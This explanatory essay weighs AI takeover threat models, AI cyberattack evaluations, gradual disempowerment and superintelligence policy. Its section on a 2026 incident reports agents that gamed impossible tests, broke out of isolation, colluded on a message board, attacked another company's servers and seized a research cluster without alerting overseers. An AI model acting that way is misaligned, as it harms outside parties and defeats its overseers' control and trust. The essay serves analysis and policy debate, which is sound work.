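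With today's robots, an AI that killed everyone would probably shut down soon afterwards. If it wanted to keep running, it would have a strong reason to keep people alive until it could replace them. This may provide some protection against extinction in the next few years, but only if the AI cares about its own future and judges its situation correctly. It would not prevent a system from causing a disaster by mistake or pursuing a deadly goal it can achieve before the power fails.

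An AI's reliance on people for physical work also does little to prevent a permanent loss of human control. Power station staff would keep coming to work if an AI controlled the company that paid them, and they might not know that it did. The AI could take control without robots, which it would need only to replace human workers.

### Robots that build robots

Binder argues that AI could replace human workers faster than most economists expect, leading to what he calls an industrial explosion. Today, an economy that builds more factories soon runs out of people to work in them. But if AI can do all mental work, he argues, it can also operate robots, and robots can build more robots. The economy can then produce workers as well as factories, so growth compounds.

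Binder estimated how long a fully automated economy would take to produce a second copy of all its mines, power stations, factories and robots. He used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and machinery it takes to produce aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. His estimate is roughly a year, or well under two years with construction delays. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If an automated economy consumed half its output and reinvested the rest, it would double every 20 months.

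Small differences in the doubling time soon become large:

output after t years = starting output × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

Output that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, while output that doubles every two years grows less than sixfold. Binder expects doubling times closer to two years if the economy stops using fossil fuels.

A cheap robot could pay for itself quickly. If it costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. A robot that worked at half a person's speed would take 12 weeks. These figures leave out repairs and electricity, but either robot would be an extraordinary investment.

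The start would be slower, because the world has few suitable robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

Denain and Rivière estimated how many humanoid robots factories could build if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, with ordinary engineers and workers still running production. Demand would be enormous, but a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

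The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that convert a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. A typical humanoid uses six of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids if robot makers bought them all. Suppliers could expand production, since these gears are far easier to make than computer chips, but more dexterous hands need many more of them. If Brooks is right that robots need much better hands, robots will also be harder to build in large numbers.

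Labour would not be much of an obstacle to mass-producing humanoid robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and up to 120,000 to run them. But ten million humanoids a year is very few compared with a world workforce of more than three billion. An AI that wanted to do without people would have no use for hairdressers or schoolteachers, but it would have to replace enough workers to run mining, energy, transport and chip-making.

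Binder also considers jobs that robots may never learn. If people must still do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This works only if the freed workers have the right skills and live in the right places. A driver, for example, cannot quickly retrain as a specialist who adjusts chip-making equipment. Tables of purchases also don't show how long a community will fight a new mine. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the process but thinks no country could resist for long, because its neighbours would get rich.

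The explosion starts only after AI can do nearly all human mental work at a competitive cost. This is his largest assumption, and he says current systems are not close to meeting it. So the argument gives no reason to expect AGI sooner, and today's robot sales are hardly evidence for or against it. The argument is about how long AI would depend on people after AGI arrived. On these estimates, it would do so for at least several years, and during that time people who noticed a problem could still refuse to maintain the machines. The period could be shorter if AI improved robots and factories much faster than human engineers do, a possibility Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out.

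Binder also worries about the people who would own the robots. If economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A government with an automated economy and army could ignore a general strike, even if its AI did exactly as it was told.

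## Connected devices and reliance on automated systems

Connected devices are everyday and industrial objects that contain a small computer and link to a network, such as doorbell cameras, electricity meters, hospital drip pumps and the controllers in a waterworks. Software can usually do much less through one of these devices than through a robot, since the device may have only a thermometer and a switch. But a robot lets software act in only one place, while software can reach a great many connected devices at once.

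Each connected device gives software a new sensor, a new control, or both. A smart thermostat, for example, can detect when a house is empty and turn on the heating. Someone who breaks into one thermostat can inconvenience a single household, but someone who controls a million two-kilowatt electric heaters can switch them all on at once and add two gigawatts to electricity demand, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

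The research firm IoT Analytics counted 18.5 billion connected devices in 2024 and forecasts 39 billion for 2030 (IoT Business News, *State of IoT 2025*, 2025). The forecast implies growth of about 13% a year. Salivio reports that the total reached 21.1 billion by the end of 2025 and that businesses had 45% of the connections (*Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy*, 2026). Saunders gives a far lower figure for 2025, just over 4 billion connections, probably because she counts only those that network operators can charge for (*Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, 2026). Neither total measures danger well, because a soil moisture sensor counts as much as the controller of a gas valve.

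### Mirai and Stuxnet

Attackers were doing serious harm through such devices long before language models could write software. In 2016 three young men in the United States created Mirai, a program that built a botnet, which is a large group of machines controlled by an intruder without their owners' knowledge. Mirai searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and home routers, and tried to log in with about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords, which many owners had never changed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. In October 2016 an attacker used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with so much traffic that many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix for hours.

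Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged machinery. It attacked programmable logic controllers, which SIGNAL Media describes as specialised industrial computers that read sensors and operate equipment such as circuit breakers and gas valves. At Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The plant's controllers were not connected to the internet, so someone probably carried the program in on a memory stick.

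Neither program had any general intelligence. Mirai worked through a list of passwords, and Stuxnet followed instructions from experts who knew the target plant in detail. Attacks like Stuxnet have been rare because few people have the expertise and money to carry them out. An AI system could make them far more common by supplying the expertise cheaply, even if it were not superintelligent.

### Whether more possible harm means less time

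Connecting more devices increases the damage that a capable AI system could do, but it is little evidence about when such a system will arrive, because it does not make any AI model better at reasoning.

A natural reply is that if each failure would do more harm, people should be willing to wait less long before they prepare. A simple calculation supports this:

expected harm from waiting = years of waiting × yearly chance of a disaster × harm per disaster

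Suppose a city estimates that its water supply has a 2% chance of a serious attack each year, and that an attack would cause $100 million in damage. Each year the city delays better security then costs $2 million on average, so a council that will tolerate an expected loss of $10 million can wait five years. If the city connects more of its pumps and the possible damage doubles, the council can wait only two and a half years, even though the chance of an attack has not changed.

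The reply works well for disasters that people can recover from, but less well for superintelligence risk. Human extinction would be equally bad however many devices were connected, so more devices can add to that risk only by making an AI's attempt to take control more likely to succeed. For a superintelligence the difference may be small, because it could also work through people, money and the computers that already run banks and power stations. A weaker system has fewer alternatives, so the harm it does may depend on whether it can reach a country's pumps and switches.

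Connecting insecure equipment can also lengthen the lead time, because industrial machines stay in service for decades. BCS, the British professional body for computing, points out that many of their control systems were not designed with security in mind. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and its head, Richard Horne, linked three quarters of them to hostile states. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns*, the agency considers it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known weaknesses in the older technology in this infrastructure. A company can install a software fix in an afternoon if one exists, but replacing a controller that nobody can fix may mean shutting down a plant. In an assessment covering the period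 to 2027, the NCSC also says that building AI into infrastructure "almost certainly" gives attackers more targets.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has been measuring how well AI can attack networks without human help. It builds simulated networks, gives a model a goal such as taking over the whole system, and counts how often the model succeeds.

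In AISI's test "The Last Ones", taking over a small company network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to finish the test. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest test so far, represents a company doing sensitive research. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in.

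| Model | Simulated network | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | Cooling Tower | none |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Cooling Tower | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
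| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports the results for the newer version of Mythos, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for Zero Energy. With only ten attempts, luck could easily explain the difference between three successes and six. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are harder to attribute to luck, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that only about 5% of the time.

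In the early failures on Cooling Tower, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office computers they had to get through before reaching the industrial controllers, The Decoder reports. Those failures therefore did not show that the controllers are hard for AI to attack. Zero Energy simulates offices and research departments, so Astra's success there does not directly show what it could do to machinery, but attackers often reach machinery through office computers.

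AISI told the models what to achieve in Zero Energy but not how. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the test, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

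The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and no human or AI defenders were watching the network. A setup error also gave the models direct access to internal services that they should have had to break into other machines to reach. But the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

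AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. This fairly describes the models' skill, since a bigger budget or a human guide would probably improve the results. But Astra might do worse against a company whose security staff notice an intruder and cut it off.

AI's ability to attack networks is growing much faster than the number of connected devices. In February AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The number of connected devices is growing 13% a year, which means it takes more than five years to double. AISI also finds that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by four to six months, so Haigh expects skills like Astra's to be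 freely available during 2027.

### The Hugging Face incident

In AISI's tests, people tell a model to attack a network built for the purpose, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked real systems without anyone telling them to. OpenAI had given them a set of security exercises and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

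Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, running their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtaining some private data and credentials for its internal messaging. Agents later gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected.

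The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for answers. Either way, they were trying to pass a test, and the attack could not have helped them. Most already had the secret codes they needed to submit, but they acted on the false assumption that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes.

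Agents often recognised that breaking into another company was not part of their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. OpenAI's security staff noticed on 19 July, eight days after the main intrusion began, although another team at the company had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

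The incident is strong evidence that current agents can escape isolation, divide up work and continue doing something they recognise as out of bounds. It also fits Bostrom's claim that very different goals lead to the same means. Although the agents were only pursuing a test score, OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

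The incident is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Breaking into computers is one skill, and AISI's tests had already shown how quickly models were improving at it. The agents got in each other's way and misunderstood their own test. They were also running with reduced safeguards. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent behind the intrusion "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what was happening. Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so they may have missed something.

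OpenAI calls the attack a warning shot, as does one of the investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence. People who already expected agents to cheat under pressure have learned little about the agents from the attack, but it should surprise anyone who assumed that a leading AI company would notice 1,200 of them conspiring on its own servers.

### Dangerous without being general

Incidents like this suggest that AI can become dangerous before it matches people at everything, contrary to a common assumption. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a model could help an expert make a biological weapon, or carry out damaging cyberattacks at scale, while being mediocre at everything else. It predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from such systems, because AI has so far improved unevenly. Arguments over what counts as AGI, or when it will arrive,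 therefore do little to settle how soon AI could do great harm.

Transformer makes an exception for loss of control, which it says does depend on AGI. The Hugging Face attack qualifies that claim, because OpenAI lost control of part of its own research systems for days to agents that were not AGI by most definitions. A permanent loss would be harder to bring about, because a system would have to keep defeating everyone who tried to shut it down, and they could change their methods whenever one failed. That seems to require either broad ability or a world so dependent on the system that shutting it down would do too much harm.

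### When switching off costs too much

People can depend on an automated system so heavily that stopping it does more damage than leaving it on. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The update caused this much disruption, without any attacker or intelligent machine, because many organisations relied on the same software and had no quick substitute.

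Useful automation can produce this dependence step by step. At first, an employee does the work and a program checks it. The program proves reliable, so they swap roles. Employees rarely find errors, so they check less carefully, and the employer cuts the number of checkers. Ten years later, the people who could do the job themselves have retired, so although the company can still switch the program off, it would have no one to do the work.

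Some evidence suggests skills can fade much sooner than that. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help spot growths during bowel examinations. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the drop.

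Dependence on AI makes superintelligence risk more urgent even if it does not bring superintelligence closer. If society would need five years to relearn how to run its hospitals and power grids without AI before it could realistically switch AI off, the deadline for acting moves five years earlier.

### Kasirzadeh's two kinds of risk

Most accounts of AI catastrophe end with a single event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually discuss these harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs, as ethical or social problems.

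Her argument needs three things to be true. The harms have to last long enough to add up, they have to weaken a society's ability to recover, and there has to be a threshold beyond which it cannot recover at all. A society that repairs a fixed share of its problems each year shows why recovery is so important. If new harm arrives at a constant rate, the total settles at this level:

lasting damage = new damage per year ÷ share repaired per year

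If a society suffers 5 units of new damage a year and repairs a quarter of the total each year, the damage levels off at 20 units. If AI also weakened the courts and newspapers that repair the damage, and the share repaired each year fell to a tenth, the total would climb to 50 units even if the amount of new damage stayed the same. A society that would collapse at 40 units would therefore survive at the first repair rate but not at the second.

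Harms do not have to accumulate, and skeptics can point out that societies have recovered from wars, epidemics and depressions. Nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether there is one. Even a collapse of institutions would fall well short of extinction unless something stopped the survivors from rebuilding. The argument for accumulative risk is most convincing as a reason to think that a society already in trouble would handle a dangerous AI badly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes small disruptions that weaken a society until a critical event sets off the catastrophe.

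### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen through changes that each look sensible at the time.

They extend Binder's point about governments and taxpayers to all of society, arguing that economies and cultures also serve people partly because they need them. But this dependence is clearly not people's only protection. Oil brings in a lot of money with few workers, and though many oil-rich states have repressive governments, Norway stayed a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that such institutions can survive, at least for several decades, after a government stops needing its citizens' labour.

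AI then becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, and anyone who holds back loses out to competitors. For example, a bank that insists on human loan officers loses customers to one that answers in seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow diffusion counts against this happening quickly, and laws can reserve some decisions for people. But the argument doesn't depend on speed. If each year's automation is profitable and hard to reverse, slow adoption only delays the result.

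Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses in one part of society weaken people's ability to correct the others. Citizens who no longer earn wages cannot strike, and they have less money to support a party or a newspaper. Companies that rely on AI can then press for laws that suit them, while AI-written news and entertainment shape what voters want. A critic can answer that people would still have votes and property, and that AI could give ordinary citizens legal and economic advice that only the rich can afford today. As long as voters can pass a law and officials carry it out, people have not lost control, even if few of them have jobs. The argument therefore depends on showing that elections would stop working, which unemployment alone does not prove.

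The last claim is that people could lose their influence permanently. This could happen even if change were slow enough that people should have time to notice and turn back, because no single step would look like the one to resist, and each would make turning back harder. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit, points out that both accounts assume technical progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. This is questionable because a country with mass unemployment and failing institutions might struggle to keep building data centres, or its voters might refuse to allow them. Either would interrupt the process, though perhaps only after a great deal of harm.

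Kulveit and colleagues write that people could lose their influence "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities", but this does not mean that today's AI would be enough. To replace people as workers, officials, soldiers and artists, machines would between them have to do nearly everything that people do for pay. That is close to general intelligence, although a large collection of specialised services, like the one Drexler described, could provide it without any single system outthinking humanity. Replacing people completely would also require capable robots, because some of the work is physical. A partial loss of influence would require much less. A government could give up real control over welfare payments or policing to existing software if its officials stopped checking the results.

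In gradual disempowerment, ordinary automation is itself how people lose control, not just a sign of a later danger. This could happen even if superintelligence arrives in 2100 or never. The figures that would show it happening differ from those in most AI forecasts, and include how often officials overrule a program's recommendation, how many people can still do the work without the program, and how long an organisation could operate with it switched off.

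## How much policy attention superintelligence should get now

A government deciding how much attention superintelligence deserves needs to estimate how soon it might arrive and how long adequate safeguards would take. News about automation mostly affects the estimate of arrival, but governments have more control over how long safeguards take.

### What the act-by date implies

Suppose safeguards take five years to develop and work starts today. If superintelligence arrives before they are ready, people will be unprepared. If advances in automation raise the chance of that from 5% to 20%, people become four times as likely to be unprepared, although the safeguards will still probably be ready in time.

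The same forecasts can be used to estimate how much a delay increases the risk. Suppose each of the five years contributes 4 percentage points to the 20%, and the sixth year adds another 4. Because the work takes five years, starting a year late raises the chance of being unprepared from 20% to 24%. On the lower forecast, with 1 percentage point for each year, it rises from 5% to 6%. The chance that superintelligence arrives next year doesn't affect this increase, because the work couldn't be finished by then even if it started now.

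If safeguards take thirty years, even people with slow forecasts may have reason to start now. Adamczewski's cautious reading of the AI Impacts survey gave a 20% chance that machines can do all human work by 2048, and a 50% chance by 2073. A straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2056, thirty years from now. The figure for superintelligence should be lower, since it is a harder goal. But someone whose best guess is the 2070s could still see a substantial chance that a thirty-year programme would finish too late.

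Uncertainty about how long safeguards will take can have the same effect as a forecast of earlier superintelligence. An official might see a 5% chance of superintelligence within five years and a 35% chance within thirty, and think safeguards are equally likely to take five years or thirty. The chance that superintelligence arrives before the safeguards are ready is then the average, 20%. This is as high as in the more alarming forecast above, even though the official thinks an early arrival is unlikely.

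If superintelligence arrives before society is prepared, catastrophe is possible but not certain. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 10%, a 20% chance of being unprepared means a 2% chance of catastrophe. That is still very high for a harm this large, but it depends on the 10% figure, which nobody can measure.

### How long safeguards take

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* points out that nobody knows how long it will take to give AI ethical goals, solve the other technical problems or make an arms race less likely. It concludes that people should start this work early, even if smarter-than-human AI is a century away.

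Experience so far gives only a lower limit on how long the problem will take to solve. Bostrom's book brought it to wide attention in 2014. Twelve years later, Chan and colleagues still describe using AI systems to reliably oversee other AI systems as an unsolved problem, and report that recent models have become harder to oversee. But many more people work on safety now than in 2014, and they have capable systems to experiment on, so research could progress much more in the next twelve years than it did in the last twelve.

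Laws and treaties leave better records. The few examples below start from different points, but they give a rough idea of the range.

| Measure | Starting point | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on the safety of leading AI models | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| EU AI Act | European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years |
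| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy ozone | Scientists' warning, 1974 | 1989 | 15 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Negotiating group set up, 1980 | 1997 | 17 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Opened for signature, 1996 | Not yet | 30 years so far |

Even a law that passes quickly can take years to prepare and put into effect. California's governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in 2024, so the debate there had lasted almost two years by the time SB 53 took effect. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, but its duties for high-risk uses still did not apply at the end of 2026. Regulators also have to hire people who understand the technology before they can enforce anything.

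A frightening event can speed up an international agreement. In July 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis alarmed all three countries, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed the text of a partial ban on nuclear tests in ten days. It took effect that October. But they had also been negotiating over tests since 1958, so their diplomats already knew what the others might accept and how to detect a test in the atmosphere. Governments have not prepared to the same extent for an agreement on AI, and a model trained inside a building is harder to detect than a nuclear test in the atmosphere.

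### Reasons to wait

The simplest reason to wait is that rules written before anyone knows how superintelligence would work may be the wrong ones. In 2016 the most celebrated AI systems learned to play games by trial and error. A law written for them would have missed language models, which learned mostly from text and soon became the main concern.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two more examples in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A law might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", although a program that reads scanned forms is fairly harmless and one that rejects claims is not. A law might also make the company that trains a general model responsible for every use of it, including uses the company cannot foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that such rules freeze business models and products before anyone knows which work well.

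People may also learn more about a risk later. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and further measurements soon settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may be zero and research could show this. They count catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI with unintended goals causes a disaster, as speculative. They argue that companies will not let a system make important decisions until it has behaved well in less important ones. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will switch it off long before it controls a factory.

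False alarms are another drawback. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. The leading companies carried on, and no catastrophe followed. The letter had not predicted one by any particular date, but people who thought it had may trust the next warning less. By the 2025 Paris summit, governments had turned their attention away from existential risk, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). Nobody has shown that earlier warnings caused this, and commercial rivalry is at least as plausible a cause.

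Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument is stronger against banning a kind of research than against collecting information about it.

### When waiting pays

The value of waiting for more research depends on whether the results will arrive before a disaster does. Suppose a strict licensing law would cost $10 billion, and there is a 20% chance that the danger it addresses is real. If the danger is real, it will cause a $100 billion disaster unless the law is in force. Two years of research will show whether it is real, but the disaster may happen first.

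If the government passes the law now, it pays $10 billion for certain. If it never acts, it loses $20 billion on average. If it waits, and passes the law only if the research finds a real danger, then:

average cost of waiting = 20% × ($10 billion + chance of being too late × $100 billion)

The government could also spend $1 billion now to draft the law and train inspectors, so that the law can take effect as soon as the results come in. Suppose this cuts the chance of being too late by four fifths.

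| Policy | Average cost if the chance of being too late is 10% | Average cost if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the law now | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Wait | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| Wait, with the law prepared | $3.4 billion | $5 billion |

Waiting without preparation is cheaper than passing a law now if the chance of being too late is below 40%. Preparing the law and then waiting is cheapest in both columns. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion instead, waiting without preparation is cheaper than passing a law now only if the chance of being too late is below 4%.

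Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck, but AI catastrophe has neither a record nor a precise model. The numbers in such a table would indeed be guesses, but the example still shows that the argument for waiting depends on research producing an answer in time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that evidence will ever bring the two camps together, and consider expert consensus unlikely. A government that waits for agreement may therefore miss the act-by date without learning what it needs to know.

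### Options that close

Some choices are hard to reverse. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives older examples of problems that grew worse while people waited: antibiotic-resistant bacteria, city housing shortages and the American national debt. In each case, modest action decades ago would have helped. These examples show only that delay can make a problem worse, not how often it does, because people don't list the problems that went away by themselves.

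The AI Futures Project also objects to treating speculative risks as a separate category. Narayanan and Kapoor offer nuclear war as a risk that isn't speculative, but forecasters disagree about how likely it is too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 were below 16%, and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

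The project compares the dispute with one that the economist Tyler Cowen described on 3 March 2020. Some people expected a pandemic because the new coronavirus was spreading so fast in Wuhan. Others thought this assumed too much, because very bad outcomes are rare and nobody had shown that the virus would spread as easily elsewhere. The project concludes that people who are very unsure whether something is safe should not act as if they were sure. This is a sound general rule, but the comparison favours the project's side. Pandemics had happened before, and anyone could watch this one grow week by week, whereas no superintelligence has ever existed.

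Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research, collect evidence and be ready to change course, rather than assume that AI is safe. Their argument that companies will test a system in minor jobs first is more open to objection, because a system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass those tests. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings. They may be right, but the lead time would then include the years needed to solve that problem.

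Governments can write rules now that take effect only under stated conditions. For example, a law could require outside inspectors at any company whose AI systems do more than half of its research without close supervision. If that never happened, the law would cost very little. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as the evidence comes in, because they expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace ordinary lawmaking. The weakness of such a rule is that it may not take effect when it should. Companies may redefine "research" or "supervision" to stay below the threshold, and a government that receives no figures from companies won't know when one has crossed it.

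### Overpopulation on Mars, again

Ng argued in 2015 that superintelligence was far off and that worrying about it now was not useful. He compared it to overpopulation on Mars, asking how anyone could "productively worry" about that when nobody had set foot there. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, treat this as a preference for problems that people already understand well.

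Comparing the risk from superintelligence to overpopulation on Mars is comforting because overpopulation would come slowly. Settlers would see the colony filling up and could stop more ships from coming. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell instead compared it to moving the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe or eat on arrival. Engineers have to solve those problems before the first landing, however far off it is.

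Neither comparison shows whether early work can achieve anything. Ng had a point about this in 2015, because safety researchers then had to reason about machines that did not yet exist. Researchers can now study real models that deceive people, cheat on tests and break out of isolation. Waiting did bring better knowledge, as Ng's argument would suggest, but there is now much less reason to keep waiting.

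A similar misunderstanding arose over Bostrom's book. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom never assumed in his argument that it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who recount this exchange, think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable work on superintelligence risk is today, so a better forecast would not have settled the matter.

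### The White House report of 2016

The best-known official argument for giving superintelligence little attention comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Obama White House published in October 2016. The council expected AGI to be at least decades away and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

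The council based its reasoning partly on timing, but it also believed the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended tackling the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, while funding research on more distant abilities and how to manage them. It also wanted the government to monitor AI research around the world for early warning of important changes.

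If the best policies are the same whether or not superintelligence is near, forecasts of it don't matter to a government. This argument is powerful, but it fails if someone finds a policy that is worth adopting only if superintelligence may be near. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) looked for such policies in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, asking what is distinctive about the prospect of superintelligence and which considerations should therefore get extra weight in long-term policy. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the OSTP's low estimate of AI's impact had led to weak recommendations on openness.

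In 2016 it was hard to name a good policy that depended on how seriously a government took the risk of superintelligence, but it is easier now. For example, a government worried about an intelligence explosion needs to know how much of an AI company's research the company's own models do, while a government concerned only with privacy or discrimination has no reason to ask. The council's timeline also looks less reliable now, because many forecasters expect human-level AI before 2036, which the council thought very unlikely.

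### Four later positions

In July 2025, Brookings, a research institute in Washington, accepted that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous but wanted policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It argued that there was "plenty of time" to solve the problem because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician.

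Brookings' premise about AI research no longer holds, because AI already does much of that work at Anthropic. Even when it held, the premise was not enough to show that there was "plenty of time." That also depends on how long the solution would take, and Brookings estimated only how far away the danger was.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb a shock and keep working. They would protect the press, the labour market and whistleblowers, build technical expertise in government, and require developers of high-stakes systems to be open about them. They also want early warning systems and better defences against known dangers. They call these "no regret" policies because they expect the policies to help however AI develops. Their position is close to the council's view that the same policies suit both futures, but it does not depend on a date.

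The AI Futures Project agrees with much of the list but doubts that such measures would be enough against a machine far more capable than its opponents. It argues that ordinary security works against ordinary criminals, but nobody would rely on a good password against a determined foreign intelligence service. The project thinks the main task is to ensure that a superintelligence does not want to harm people. If this is right, resilience would be worth having, but the main task would still remain, and it would take the longest.

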